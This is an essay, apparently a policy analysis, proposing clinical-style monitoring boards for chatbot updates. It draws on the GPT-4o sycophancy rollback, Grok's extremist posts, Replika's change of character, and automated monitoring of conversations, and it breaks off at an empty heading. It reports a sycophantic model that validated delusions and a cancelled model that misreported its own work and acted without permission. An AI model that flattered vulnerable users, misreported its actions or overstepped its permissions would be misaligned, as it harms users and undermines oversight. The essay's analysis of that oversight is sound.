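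The A/B test could hardly have caught this, because a model that has learned to win approval will do well on a test that measures approval. The figures on daily use were no better a check. In an earlier study, OpenAI's safety researchers and a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had followed 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month, and the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Lonely or distressed people may use chatbots more, so the study doesn't prove that heavy use caused the harm. But it does mean that OpenAI couldn't take a rise in daily use as a sign that its users were doing well.

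OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, although its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged flattery. Its researchers were also studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot. Hill and Valentino-DeVries note that Anthropic, a competitor, had developed an evaluation for sycophancy in 2022.

### Who objected, and what happened to the objection

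Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, noticed a problem with HH. A member of the team told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that HH "felt off." It did too much to keep conversations going and praised users in over-the-top language.

Accounts differ on how specific the warning was. According to OpenAI, its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, though some testers said the model felt slightly off and some were more concerned about its tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that Model Behavior had set up a channel on Slack, the office messaging service, to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be accurate if the discussion never became a formal finding, but that would be a poor defense of the process, because it would mean the company had no official way to raise its most relevant warning.

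OpenAI then gave more weight to good metrics than to a few experts' unease, a decision it later called "the wrong call." The decision was less foolish than it looks now, because experts who review every release will often find something they dislike, and a company that stopped for every vague complaint would ship very little. But these experts were judging the model's manner, which the metrics barely measured, so good scores did not address their concerns.

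Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, oversaw the update. Neither OpenAI nor the Times reporters say who made the final decision, and OpenAI's account describes no role for the safety committee on its board of directors. The Model Behavior team could object to the launch but evidently couldn't block it.

### Five days in April

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday, April 24, and finished on Friday. The company expected the change to be subtle, so it did little to announce it. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, did post on X that the update had improved the model's intelligence and personality.

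Users complained right away. One asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. OpenAI says the model also validated people's doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

Staff spent the weekend watching user feedback and other internal signals. The update had already reached everyone, so there was presumably no group left on the old version for a fair comparison. By Sunday they could see that the model was misbehaving. Late that night they edited the system prompt to reduce the worst of it, and on Monday they started returning users to the previous version. The rollback took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable and avoid new faults.

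The company moved quickly once it had decided to act, but anyone could see the fault in a single reply. If the update had instead made users slightly more isolated over three months, a weekend of reading complaints would not have revealed it.

### The earlier version was flattering too

The rollback solved only part of the problem. OpenAI returned users to a version from late March, known internally as GG, which was one of "the last couple of" updates that Altman acknowledged had made the chatbot too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI kept GG because an earlier version would have lacked some of the model's recent gains in mathematics, science and coding.

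The people with the most power over the product had a warning about this behavior about a month before HH came out. In March, Altman and other leaders received a wave of odd emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe to them. Altman forwarded the messages to a few senior colleagues and asked them to look into it.

They did not know how common it was. OpenAI's investigators were searching conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child abuse material, but were not yet looking for signs of psychological distress. Like individual heart attacks in a drug trial, the emails could raise a suspicion but couldn't show whether an update was responsible.

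The same difficulty applies to the harms that came to light later. The Times found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. Some of the conversations are damning, but these cases don't show how much worse GG was than the version before it, and an A/B test of HH against GG couldn't have shown that either.

### What OpenAI promised, and what it has done since

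OpenAI published its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, when the rollback was barely complete. The company said it had relied too much on short-term feedback and would weight long-term satisfaction heavily. It also promised to let more users try changes before release and to offer a choice of default personalities.

In the longer account, published on May 2, OpenAI made firmer commitments, saying it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and formally approve the model's behavior before each launch. It would treat problems of personality, reliability, deception and made-up facts as reasons to block a launch, even if A/B results were good and the only evidence of a problem was a tester's judgment. It planned an extra trial phase with volunteers for some updates. It also said it would announce even subtle changes and explain their known limitations.

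These were sensible reforms, and the promise to block a launch based on qualitative evidence would have applied to HH. But they left OpenAI in charge of every step, from choosing the tests and reading the results to deciding whether testers' concerns were serious enough to block a launch.

Commercial pressure on those decisions continued. In August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default. It flattered people less and was more likely to challenge delusions, and outside psychiatrists who compared it with GPT-4o found it better at detecting mental health problems. But some users found it cold. In October, Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told employees that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. His message linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. Turley was thus responsible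 for both ChatGPT's updates and its growth. This arrangement is common at software companies, but people who run drug trials try hard to avoid it.

Some evidence suggests that OpenAI's process has become stricter. In September 2026 it canceled GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. According to Pearl's *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (2026), the model was less lazy than its predecessor, but it was also less honest about what it had done and more likely to push ahead with tasks without asking permission. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (IANS, *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests*, 2026).

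In this case, OpenAI acted on the internal warning and cancelled a planned release because of deception, which its tests had mostly only tracked in early 2025. But it is easier for a company to block a model that misreports its own work than one that flatters, because customers will dislike misreporting as soon as they discover it, while many enjoy flattery.

People outside OpenAI still have very little evidence about how ChatGPT's behavior changes. In August 2026, users noticed ChatGPT swearing more, which TechRadar covered in *ChatGPT has suddenly started dropping a lot more f-bombs lately*. The following month, some users complained that its flattery was as bad as ever, but TechRadar's *ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless* reported a different impression after five tests. Five tests by one journalist can't settle whether the complaint was right, but OpenAI could get much closer to an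 answer with the conversations it already has.

### Taking GPT-4o away

Withdrawing a version can also hurt people. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Some users had become attached to the old model and felt they had lost a friend. Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* reports that the company reversed the decision within 24 hours after overwhelming requests from paying customers. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) notes that only paying subscribers regained access.

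OpenAI had reason to expect this reaction. In its study with MIT, the heaviest users had more emotional conversations with the chatbot and sometimes called it pet names. Even professional testers of a new voice feature in 2024 told it "I'll miss you" when their work ended. The executives who planned the GPT-5 launch could have kept the old model available for a few months, but either nobody raised the point with them or they didn't think it mattered enough.

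It is hard to say whether bringing GPT-4o back was right. Subscribers had asked for more time to adjust, some of them because they relied on the model for creative work, and suddenly removing a chatbot can be cruel to someone who talks to it every day. But GPT-4o was known for telling people what they wanted to hear, and the users who missed it most may have included those it served worst. A count of complaints doesn't distinguish these users from those the model helped. It also leaves out people who were better off without the model but didn't say so, and in this case the complaints that influenced the decision came from customers who could cancel a subscription.

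OpenAI handled the final retirement of GPT-4o more carefully, announcing on January 29, 2026, that the model would leave ChatGPT on February 13. It said that the newer GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 now offered more warmth and more control over tone, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day (OpenAI, 2026). ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of daily users, so 0.1% could easily be a few hundred thousand people. If the figure includes free users, who couldn't select GPT-4o, then the share among users who could was higher.

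Two weeks' notice is short for someone who has relied on the same model for over a year. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, the company also removed GPT-5.1, one of the replacements, from ChatGPT on March 11, less than a month after GPT-4o. Developers could still reach GPT-4o through OpenAI's programming interface, but most of the people who were attached to it had lost their usual way of talking to it.

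### Replika's sudden change of character

The best-known earlier case involved Replika, an app for creating AI companions, which many users treated as romantic partners. Kitco's *What happens when your AI chatbot stops loving you back?* (2023) describes a user named Butterworth, who had spent three years with a companion called Lily Rose. The two had "married" in the app and often engaged in sexual role-play. One day in early February 2023, Lily Rose began to rebuff him.

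The companion app Replika removed erotic role-play, and users learned of the change from their companions. PC Gamer found no official announcement or patch notes about it, though Replika's chief executive, Eugenia Kuyda, confirmed that the app no longer allowed adult content. Users described their Replikas as "lobotomized," and many grieved openly. Others demanded that the company reverse the change or gave the app one-star reviews.

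There are decent reasons to remove sexual content from an app like Replika, and the reaction doesn't prove that the company was wrong to do it, but the company should have expected it. Some years earlier, when Replika began charging for erotic messages, distraught users wrote on public forums that they needed their companions to manage depression, anxiety and suicidal tendencies. Steven Adler, who worked on safety at OpenAI at the time, described those posts to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. OpenAI was then supplying Replika's language model, and its staff argued over whether to continue. The two companies eventually stopped working together.

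So both the app's owner and its supplier had seen what happened when these companions became harder to access. In 2023 only Replika could act on that knowledge, and it could have warned users or phased the change in. In late March it restored erotic role-play for people who had joined before February, after they had spent weeks with a companion that seemed to have become someone else.

Butterworth's experience also shows that a rollback can itself harm users. Doctors taper some drugs because stopping them suddenly is dangerous, and changes to a companion app may need similar care. The usual A/B test metrics would show that users were leaving or giving bad ratings, but not whether they were annoyed or grieving.

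### A few lines of text in Grok

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, answers people who mention its account on the social network X. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, 2025, an update to surrounding software began adding old, discarded instructions to Grok's prompt. Grok soon posted antisemitic and other extremist material and called itself "MechaHitler." Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that the update was live for 16 hours before xAI temporarily disabled the chatbot on X.

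xAI later identified the lines that had done the damage. One told Grok not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct." Others told it to match the tone of the post it was answering and to keep the reply engaging. If someone wrote something hateful, Grok therefore had reason to answer in kind. The underlying language model had not changed at all.

xAI said it normally tested both the model and the finished chatbot before a release, including how the chatbot responded to different kinds of X users. These tests evidently didn't catch the faulty update, perhaps because the staff who made it thought of it as a change to the plumbing. The staff saw bad responses on the morning of July 8 and started investigating. They switched Grok off on X shortly after 3 p.m. They could have done this as soon as they saw the first responses, and waiting until they understood the cause would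 have been a poor reason to leave the chatbot running. In the event, they disabled it before they had finished the diagnosis.

xAI had already had two warnings about its prompts, though nobody outside the company could have predicted this particular error. In February 2025, users found a line in Grok's published instructions telling it to ignore sources that said Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Fortune (2025) reports that Igor Babuschkin, an xAI engineer, blamed a new employee for the edit. He wrote, "If you ask me, the system is working as it should," and said the company had reversed the edit as soon as people pointed it out.

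Publishing Grok's prompt allowed outsiders to find a bad instruction, which they couldn't have done if the change had been made through training. But users caught the edit only after it went live. In May, Grok began making false claims about hate crimes against white South Africans, and xAI said an employee had bypassed its review process to modify the chatbot. The company promised new safeguards, but less than two months later it apologized again after a software update introduced harmful instructions.

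Grok is a harder case for a monitoring board than GPT-4o. OpenAI ran an A/B test, and a board could have asked to see the results and the testers' objections. xAI seems to have run no trial of the new instructions that a board could have monitored. A board that met monthly, as torcetrapib's did, would have learned about the problem long after xAI had switched the chatbot off.

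## How far a product update resembles a clinical trial

A medical monitoring board can do its job because of how the trial is designed. Patients agree to take part and are randomly assigned to arms, and nobody yet knows which arm is better. A written plan defines success, the treatment stays the same throughout, the trial has a planned end, and a regulator is waiting for the result. A chatbot update has some of these features, depending on how the company releases it.

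| Feature of a trial | A/B test | Staged rollout | Full release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomized arms | Yes | Only if the company picks early users at random | No |
| Written protocol | Partly: an internal plan that the company can change | Often little more than a schedule | No |
| Consent | Rarely | Rarely | Rarely |
| Genuine uncertainty | Usually | Yes, but managers have mostly decided | Yes, but managers have already decided |
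| Fixed end | Yes, though it may come too soon | Ends when everyone has the change | No |
| Stable intervention | Only if the company freezes both versions | Seldom | No |
| Regulator behind the board | No | No | No |

### Random groups and a written plan

A monitoring board needs random assignment more than any other feature of a clinical trial. Once every user has the update, the board has no comparison group and can only compare this month with last month. A bad month may then be due to exams or a news story that prompts complaints, rather than to the update. A staged rollout that starts with paying subscribers has a similar flaw, because subscribers already differ from other users.

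A company can fix this fairly cheaply by keeping a small random group of users on the old version after updating everyone else, which engineers call a holdback. For a chatbot with 300 million users, a 1% holdback would be 3 million people, about 200 times as many as took part in the torcetrapib trial. The company could run the holdback for months, long enough to show harms that develop slowly.

A trial's protocol names the main outcome before anyone has results. An A/B test must have a plan too, since somebody has to choose the metrics, but the company sees results as they come in and can change the plan without telling anyone. If ratings rise while users grow lonelier, staff can decide afterward that ratings were the main outcome. To detect this, a board would need the company's plan before the test starts, though the plan could be just two pages long.

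### Users who never agreed to take part

Patients in a clinical trial know they are in one, have read about the risks, and know whom to call if something goes wrong. Platforms that run A/B tests don't ask for consent, and users rarely know about the tests, according to *An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication*. Users usually have no more say in a rollout or a full release than in an A/B test.

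If users don't know they are part of a test, the board misses many reports of harm. Someone who has become more isolated over the past month has no reason to connect this with a change in a chatbot, and may not know the chatbot changed. The company could tell users, but those who know they are testing a less flattering chatbot may judge it differently.

Lack of consent is a reason to have a board, because someone with no stake in the product should weigh the risk for people who can't weigh it themselves. The FDA requires such a board for emergency research done without informed consent.

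### Whether anyone knows which version is better

Randomizing patients is generally ethical only if nobody has good evidence that one arm is better. Most A/B tests meet this condition. Companies usually believe in their updates, but that belief isn't good evidence, just as the doctors' belief in their drugs wasn't in CAST. A company may also know that users prefer the new version without knowing whether it is good for them.

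Some product tests don't resemble a clinical trial. If a company expects a feature to hurt people, for example a chatbot that pleads with lonely users not to log off, it shouldn't run the test, and a board should object before the test starts. In a rollout, the effects may be just as uncertain as in a trial, but managers have already decided to ship, so a board that advises stopping has to persuade them that they were wrong.

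### An end date and a treatment that stays the same

Because a trial has a planned end, the board knows how much of the evidence it has seen. An A/B test can end as soon as the company has enough data to decide whether to launch, which may be well before any harm that develops slowly appears. A full release has no end date, so the board would have to choose its own review dates. Much of the secrecy around a trial also lifts when the trial ends, whereas a company can finish an A/B test and never mention it.

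The torcetrapib pill stayed the same throughout its trial, but OpenAI edited GPT-4o's system prompt three days after it began rolling out the flattering update. A company may also be running several other tests on the same users. The comparison between the two groups is still fair if both get the same additional changes, but a board that meets after three months may be judging a version that no longer exists. A standing board for the whole product, like those that oversee a drug's entire development, could at least apply what it learned from one version to the next.

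### No regulator in the background

A drug company that ignores its monitoring board still needs FDA approval to sell the drug, but the operator of an ordinary consumer chatbot in the United States can change the chatbot's behavior without anyone's permission. If the operator had a board, no agency would review the board's minutes, and the company could ignore advice it disliked with few consequences.

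Some critics want to close this gap by requiring trials before release. In *Don't let tech companies use us as guinea pigs* (The Hill, 2023), the philosopher Moti Mizrahi criticized OpenAI's policy of "gradual iterative deployment" by imagining a drug company that used the phrase to defend selling a drug with known safety problems. He would require companies to test their products on informed volunteers first. *Generative AI Chatbots Could Take Over Our Emotional Lives* (Bockting, Vasilakos and Figueroa, 2026) calls for regulators to treat general chatbots as high-risk products, like medical devices. It mentions a therapy chatbot whose maker tried it on 50,000 users without a randomized trial. The maker had enough participants for one, since Pfizer enrolled less than a third as many people for torcetrapib.

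A full trial before every update would be impractical when a company changes its chatbot every few weeks. A full trial makes more sense for a new product aimed at people in distress.

### The Facebook experiment

For one week in January 2012, Facebook changed which friends' posts 689,003 people saw in their News Feeds to test whether emotional posts were more engaging. It hid some posts containing positive words from one group, some containing negative words from another, and posts chosen at random from comparison groups. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock published the results in 2014. People who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per thousand in their own posts, and very slightly more negative ones. Hiding negative posts had an equally small opposite effect.

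The study caused an outcry, mostly over consent. The researchers wrote that users had consented by accepting Facebook's Data Use Policy when they opened their accounts. Two of them had worked on the study at Cornell University, but the university's ethics committee decided that the project fell outside its program because Facebook had run the experiment for internal purposes. In *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* (2014), the journal's editor, Verma, acknowledged that Facebook, as a private company, had no obligation to follow the Common Rule, the US government's policy for protecting research subjects, but was still concerned that it might not have properly obtained consent or let people opt out.

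A monitoring board would have had little to do in Facebook's experiment, which lasted a week and had a very small average effect. An average can still hide a bad reaction among a few depressed users, and the researchers only counted words in posts. The dispute was about whether Facebook should have started the experiment, which in medicine is a question for an ethics committee.

In *Consumer Subject Review Boards* (2013), law professor Ryan Calo pointed out that a university researcher must justify an experiment on people in advance, while a company using the same methods on thousands of customers need not, even if it means to profit at their expense. He suggested that each company studying consumers at scale set up a small committee of employees with varied training, such as law and engineering. The committee would readily approve projects clearly meant to benefit customers and look more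 closely at others, such as a study of how long moviegoers will sit through commercials before demanding a refund. In return, companies might get some protection from action by the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. In a comment quoted in Stanford CIS's *Not all creepy*, Calo said Facebook would have fared better with such a board because it would have had set criteria and a record of why it approved the study.

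Calo thought that university ethics committees would be too slow for companies and a poor fit for businesses with trade secrets. He also expected companies to try to game his alternative, review by their own employees. Those employees would find it hard to resist pressure from their employer. They would also finish their review before the first results came in, so they could not catch a harm that nobody expected.

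### Is a test worse than an untested change?

The bioethicist Michelle Meyer thought Facebook's critics were worried about the wrong thing. In her example, a chief executive wonders whether employees would save more for retirement if a letter told them what colleagues their age were saving. Few people would object if she sent everyone the old letter or everyone the new one. If she sends each letter to half the staff to find out which works, she is experimenting on people without their consent. Meyer (2015), in *New York Times Op-Ed on the A/B Illusion*, calls it an illusion to find the experiment more suspect than the untested change.

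Meyer's defense covers low-risk tests meant to show how a practice affects the people subject to it, when advance notice would spoil the results. Calo replied that companies sometimes experiment to extract money from customers, but Meyer's defense excludes such experiments. Meyer also favors outside review before the tests she defends, and thinks the Facebook researchers should have sought it and told users afterward. But she warns that ethics committees almost never check what happens once a study is under way. In medicine, monitoring boards do this checking.

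Most new products and policies do not have to be proven safe. *Two Cheers for Corporate Experimentation* (Meyer, 2015) recommends testing these continually. Meyer accepts that some innovations are risky enough to need trials in small groups before a general launch, and notes that digital companies have less excuse than most for skipping such trials because their tests are quick and cheap.

Meyer, Heck and colleagues (2019), in *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments*, investigated whether people judge an experiment more harshly than the policies it compares. In their first study, 413 people read about a hospital director who wanted to reduce deadly infections from catheters. Some read that the director would print safety precautions on every doctor's badge, others that the director would hang them on a poster in every treatment room, and the rest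 that the director would randomly assign patients to one of these methods. On a scale from 1 (very inappropriate) to 5 (very appropriate), the badges averaged 3.93, the posters 4.35 and the experiment 2.74.

The 16 studies had 5,873 participants in total and covered nine subjects, from drug prescribing to self-driving cars. Participants usually rated the experiment worse than the policies it compared, though the gap was smaller outside medicine and close to zero for basic income. Health professionals reacted much as the public did. In the four studies where the researchers sorted people's comments, 18% of those judging an experiment complained that nobody had asked for consent or given notice. Fewer than 1% of those judging a policy applied to everyone made that complaint, although nobody had consented to the policy either.

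Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019) offered a simpler explanation in *Experimentation Aversion*. Suppose that 30% of people can't eat dairy and another 30% can't eat peanuts. A dessert containing only one of these is unacceptable to 30%, but an experiment that randomly assigns people one of the two desserts is unacceptable to 60%, even if none of them dislikes experiments. When they reanalyzed seven of the nine scenarios on this basis, the average rating was 3.48 for the experiments and 3.44 for each person's less favored policy, so the aversion disappeared. They thought the other two scenarios were flawed. In one, the hospital director seemed to be withholding a lifesaving reminder from some patients for no reason.

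In *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments*, Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020) answered the critics by showing 1,955 people both policies and the experiment together. In four of five scenarios, people on average rated the experiment below the policy they liked less. The critics preferred two of those four scenarios. About a quarter of participants objected to the experiment but to neither policy. But opinion was split, with 44% ranking the experiment worst of the three options and 37% ranking it best.

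The aversion therefore seems real but far from universal, and none of the scenarios involved a chatbot. The aversion matters for a monitoring board because a company that tests a change may attract more criticism than one that releases it without testing. If the board oversaw only tests, the company would have another reason to skip them and release the same change to its users without anyone measuring the effects.

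### Monitoring drugs that are already on sale

Medicine also has a few monitoring boards that operate outside trials. *A joint industry‐sponsored data monitoring committee model* (Major‐Pedersen, McCullen and colleagues, 2020) describes one that watches for a rare thyroid cancer in people taking long-acting GLP-1 drugs, a class of diabetes medicines. The drugs had caused thyroid tumors in rodents, so the FDA required the companies selling them to jointly study the risk in people. About two people in a million develop this cancer each year, so a trial the size of torcetrapib's would average one case every 33 years.

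The study instead starts with people who already have the disease, identified through cancer registries in 28 US states, and the researchers find out whether they had taken one of the drugs. The four companies planned to continue the study for 15 years after each drug's approval.

Many of the usual clinical trial procedures make no sense in this study. The patients were not randomly assigned, and the board can't protect them because they already have cancer. "Blinded" data here hide which company's drug a patient took, so that competitors don't learn one another's results. The board sees all the data once a year. It can recommend continuing the study unchanged, modifying it, or reporting to the FDA ahead of schedule. It doesn't recommend stopping for safety, because a worrying result would be a reason to keep collecting data. The companies make the final decision.

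At each of its first five annual meetings, the board recommended continuing unchanged. Major-Pedersen and colleagues, who are employees of the four companies and paid members of the board, say this demonstrates that the oversight model is effective, but the board has not yet had to deliver bad news.

The design would still suit the worst harms attributed to chatbots, such as psychosis and suicide, which are too rare for most A/B tests to detect. Several AI companies could share one board. Researchers could start from hospital cases and ask which chatbots the patients had used. They would need records and a comparison group, because people who are becoming ill may turn to chatbots more. Cancer registries already existed, whereas Bockting and colleagues are still calling for a public register of harms linked to chatbots.

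### Agreeing on changes in advance

Medical software that uses AI directly raises the problem of a changing treatment, because its makers want to keep improving it after FDA has cleared it for sale. To address this, FDA lets a maker submit a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The plan describes the changes the maker expects to make, how it will develop and test them, and their benefits and risks. If FDA accepts the plan, the maker can make those changes without applying again. FDA's current guidance on these plans, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), is not binding, like most FDA guidance.

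Baumhardt (2025) notes in *Small Change* that the FDA wants a plan to include only a limited number of specific changes. Each change must keep the device within its intended use, according to Healthcare Dive. Ballard Spahr's *FDA Issues Guidance On AI For Medical Devices* (2025) explains that a maker that departs from the plan needs a new submission.

A chatbot company and its board could make a similar agreement. The company might be free to retrain the model on newer data or adjust its tone within set limits, if the result passed certain tests. Any other change would go to the board. The board would not have to review every update, and the company would know in advance which changes might be delayed.

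The idea would be harder to apply to a chatbot than to a device. The 2024 version of the guidance uses software for skin lesions as an example, and that software has a defined job that its maker can test. People use a chatbot for purposes as different as tax questions and grief, and a change meant to improve one use can make another worse. Changes can also interact, as they did in the GPT-4o update, so a plan would have to require testing all the changes together.

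Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that most device makers don't use predetermined change control plans (PCCPs). Some may find it hard to predict what they will want to change, and a chatbot company would find it harder.

### Which changes suit a board

A monitoring board is most useful for changes that could seriously affect people and that the company can randomize and undo. A new default model usually qualifies, as does a memory feature, a companion personality, or further training that rewards the model for pleasing users. The company could give any of these to a random group, keep a comparison group on the old version for several months, and undo the change if the results were bad.

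The company shouldn't be able to avoid the board by releasing a change to everyone at once. The charter could require the company to randomize any consequential change, or explain to the board beforehand why it can't.

Some changes have serious effects that are hard to undo. Replika restored erotic role-play weeks after removing it, but this could not reverse the distress the removal had caused. The board should see plans for such changes before the company carries them out, and could ask it to notify users or withdraw the feature gradually.

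Ordinary product surveillance suits most other updates. The company's own staff watch complaints, error rates and samples of conversations, and can switch something off at once. They can handle bug fixes, minor wording changes and urgent safety repairs, where waiting for a board meeting would only do harm. They are also the right people to catch a failure like Grok's, where anyone could see the problem and the company needed to act within minutes.

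Deciding which changes are minor is difficult because the size of an edit is a poor guide, as the few lines of old instructions in Grok showed. A better rule would be to test the chatbot on the same set of conversations before and after every change, and send the change to the board if the answers shift by more than an agreed amount, however small the edit.

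## What the board would have to measure

A shift in a chatbot's answers can show that an update deserves review, but not whether anyone is worse off. To judge that, a monitoring board has to count or score what happens to users, using the same method in both arms of the comparison. Medicine has had decades to work out how to do this for heart attacks, but the work has barely begun for AI. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) drew on three US government workshops and 87 papers and found that even the basic methods and vocabulary were immature. For example, there was no settled way to measure whether a system benefits its users.

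### How a trial decides what counts

A trial's protocol names a primary outcome, the main result used to judge whether the treatment worked. The definition has to be specific enough that two people working independently would count the same patients. A protocol might specify a heart attack, a stroke or a death from heart disease, rather than "heart trouble", and say which blood test results and ECG changes count as a heart attack. Investigators choose one primary outcome, or very few, because a trial that tests thirty will probably show an apparent effect on at least one by chance.

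Adverse events cover much more, because doctors record every harm, whatever its cause. They grade each one's severity and generally report an event as serious if it kills the patient, threatens their life, disables them or puts them in the hospital. Recording every harm allows a trial to detect harms it wasn't designed to measure. Merck ran VIGOR to count stomach bleeds, but the board could see the heart attacks because doctors had recorded those too.

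Hospitals differ in what they call a heart attack, and a doctor who suspects that a patient is on the new drug may be quicker to report one. Many trials therefore send possible events to a committee of outside specialists. Staff first remove anything from the file that might reveal which treatment the patient received. Typically, two specialists then classify the event separately, and a third settles any disagreement. The committee will still make mistakes, but it should make them about equally in both groups, so they make a difference harder to detect without favoring either treatment.

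A board monitoring a chatbot could use most of this. Its primary outcome might be users' average score on a loneliness questionnaire after three months. Its list of serious adverse events might include suicide attempts, psychiatric hospital stays and new delusions, whether or not the chatbot seemed to be involved.

It would be harder to hide from reviewers which arm a conversation came from, because anyone who reads a few replies from a flattering model may recognize it. The company could show only the user's messages to reviewers judging whether a user is in trouble, and have different reviewers judge the chatbot's replies.

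### Automated labels on conversations

Nobody can read millions of conversations, so another AI model would have to label most of them. *Automated Safety Testing and Reporting Application for Conversational Safety Monitoring* (Szoke, Hutzler and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works. Three clinicians wrote 100 imaginary conversations between users and an AI therapist, some with obvious dangers and some with subtle ones. Two people checked each conversation for eight kinds of problem, and a third settled disagreements, which arose in 49 of the 800 ratings. The researchers then compared the final ratings with those of their software, built on a version of GPT-5.

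The software caught every conversation in which the user showed even subtle signs of self-harm. It was worse at noticing bad behavior by the AI therapist, missing about a quarter of the conversations in which the therapist responded badly to thoughts of self-harm and about a third of those in which it was rude or otherwise inappropriate. Detecting the therapist's behavior matters more to a monitoring board, because an update changes how the chatbot behaves before it affects users. Real conversations are also likely to be messier than the test conversations, which clinicians wrote.

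*Large language models require a new form of oversight* (Kellogg, Ye and colleagues, 2025) argues that people must validate an AI judge separately for each thing it measures and keep checking it afterward. In an A/B test, the operator would also have to use the same judge for both arms. If the operator switched judges halfway through, an apparent rise in distress might only mean that the new judge was more sensitive.

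### OpenAI's estimates of users in distress

OpenAI has used this kind of system on real ChatGPT conversations. Its staff wrote detailed guides to the signs of several mental health problems, and outside clinicians reviewed the definitions. In *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), OpenAI estimated how often those signs appeared.

| Sign in the conversation | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
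|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% (explicit signs) | 0.05% (including implicit signs of suicidal thoughts) |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

These percentages are small, but ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026). If the October rates still held, about 630,000 people a week were showing possible signs of psychosis or mania, and about 1.35 million were showing explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Some people belong in both groups, so the two figures can't be added together.

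OpenAI gave no range around its estimates and warned that they might change materially as its methods improved. The main difficulty is false alarms. Suppose that 700 of every million users show signs of psychosis or mania. A detector that caught all 700 but wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else would flag about 10,700 people, of whom only about 1 in 15 would be a real case. If an update then doubled the real cases to 1,400, the number of flagged users would rise by only about 6%. A board that saw only the flags could easily dismiss that increase, so it would need clinicians to check a random sample of flagged conversations from each arm.

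The clinicians would not always agree either. When OpenAI had psychiatrists and psychologists rate ChatGPT's responses to people in serious distress, they agreed on whether a response was desirable 71% to 77% of the time. Two people tossing coins would agree half the time, so this agreement is weaker than it sounds. Cardiologists have an easier job because a blood test can show damage to the heart.

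The estimates also don't show whether ChatGPT made anyone ill. Any group of 900 million people includes many who are psychotic or suicidal, and without a comparison between versions, the totals are like the 42 heart attacks in a trial before they are split by arm. OpenAI presumably could have compared the same signs in its A/B tests, and that comparison would have been far more useful to a board.

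OpenAI compared versions of GPT-5, but only by their replies. On a set of difficult mental health conversations, its automated tests rated the updated version as 92% compliant with the company's guidelines, up from 27% for the previous one. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* explains that the company deliberately made these tests hard, so the error rates don't represent ordinary conversations. The improvement is large and probably worthwhile, but the purpose of better replies is better outcomes for users, which the tests didn't measure.

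The February 2026 update described new tests that simulate long conversations about mental health, but gave no new estimates of how many users were in distress. In October 2026 OpenAI released figures on teenagers' use of ChatGPT. Teenagers used it for under 15 minutes a day on average, and under 2% used it for more than three hours straight, according to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026). These figures are reassuring about the typical teenager, but a board would be more worried about the few who use it for hours at a time.

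### Surveys and complaints

Surveys can reach people whose conversations look normal. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which OpenAI and MIT researchers followed 981 ChatGPT users and gave them four standard questionnaires. These measured loneliness, how much people socialized with friends and family, compulsive use of the chatbot, and emotional dependence on it, such as distress at being separated from it.

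People in a crisis are unlikely to fill in a questionnaire, though, and people who have quit the product may never see it. If an update drives the unhappiest users away, the average score among the rest could improve. The company would have to choose a random sample from each arm before the test and follow up with everyone in it, including those who leave.

Users also misjudge their own situation. Someone who believes a chatbot has revealed the secrets of the universe may report excellent well-being. Complaints won't reveal the problem either, because users mostly complain about faults they dislike.

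Families and journalists sometimes notice problems that the user does not. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* (Chung, Bernier and Hudon, 2026) covers 71 news articles about 36 cases in which someone had a mental health crisis after using a chatbot. Of the 61 articles with enough detail to classify, 35 reported a suicide. The evidence was usually a chat log or a screenshot, and only one article cited medical or police records.

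News stories like these can alert a board to a new kind of harm, as a doctor's report of a strange reaction can alert a drug regulator. They can't show how common that harm is, because nobody knows how many similar cases went unreported, and journalists are much more likely to cover a death than a slow withdrawal from friends.

### Crisis referrals and health records

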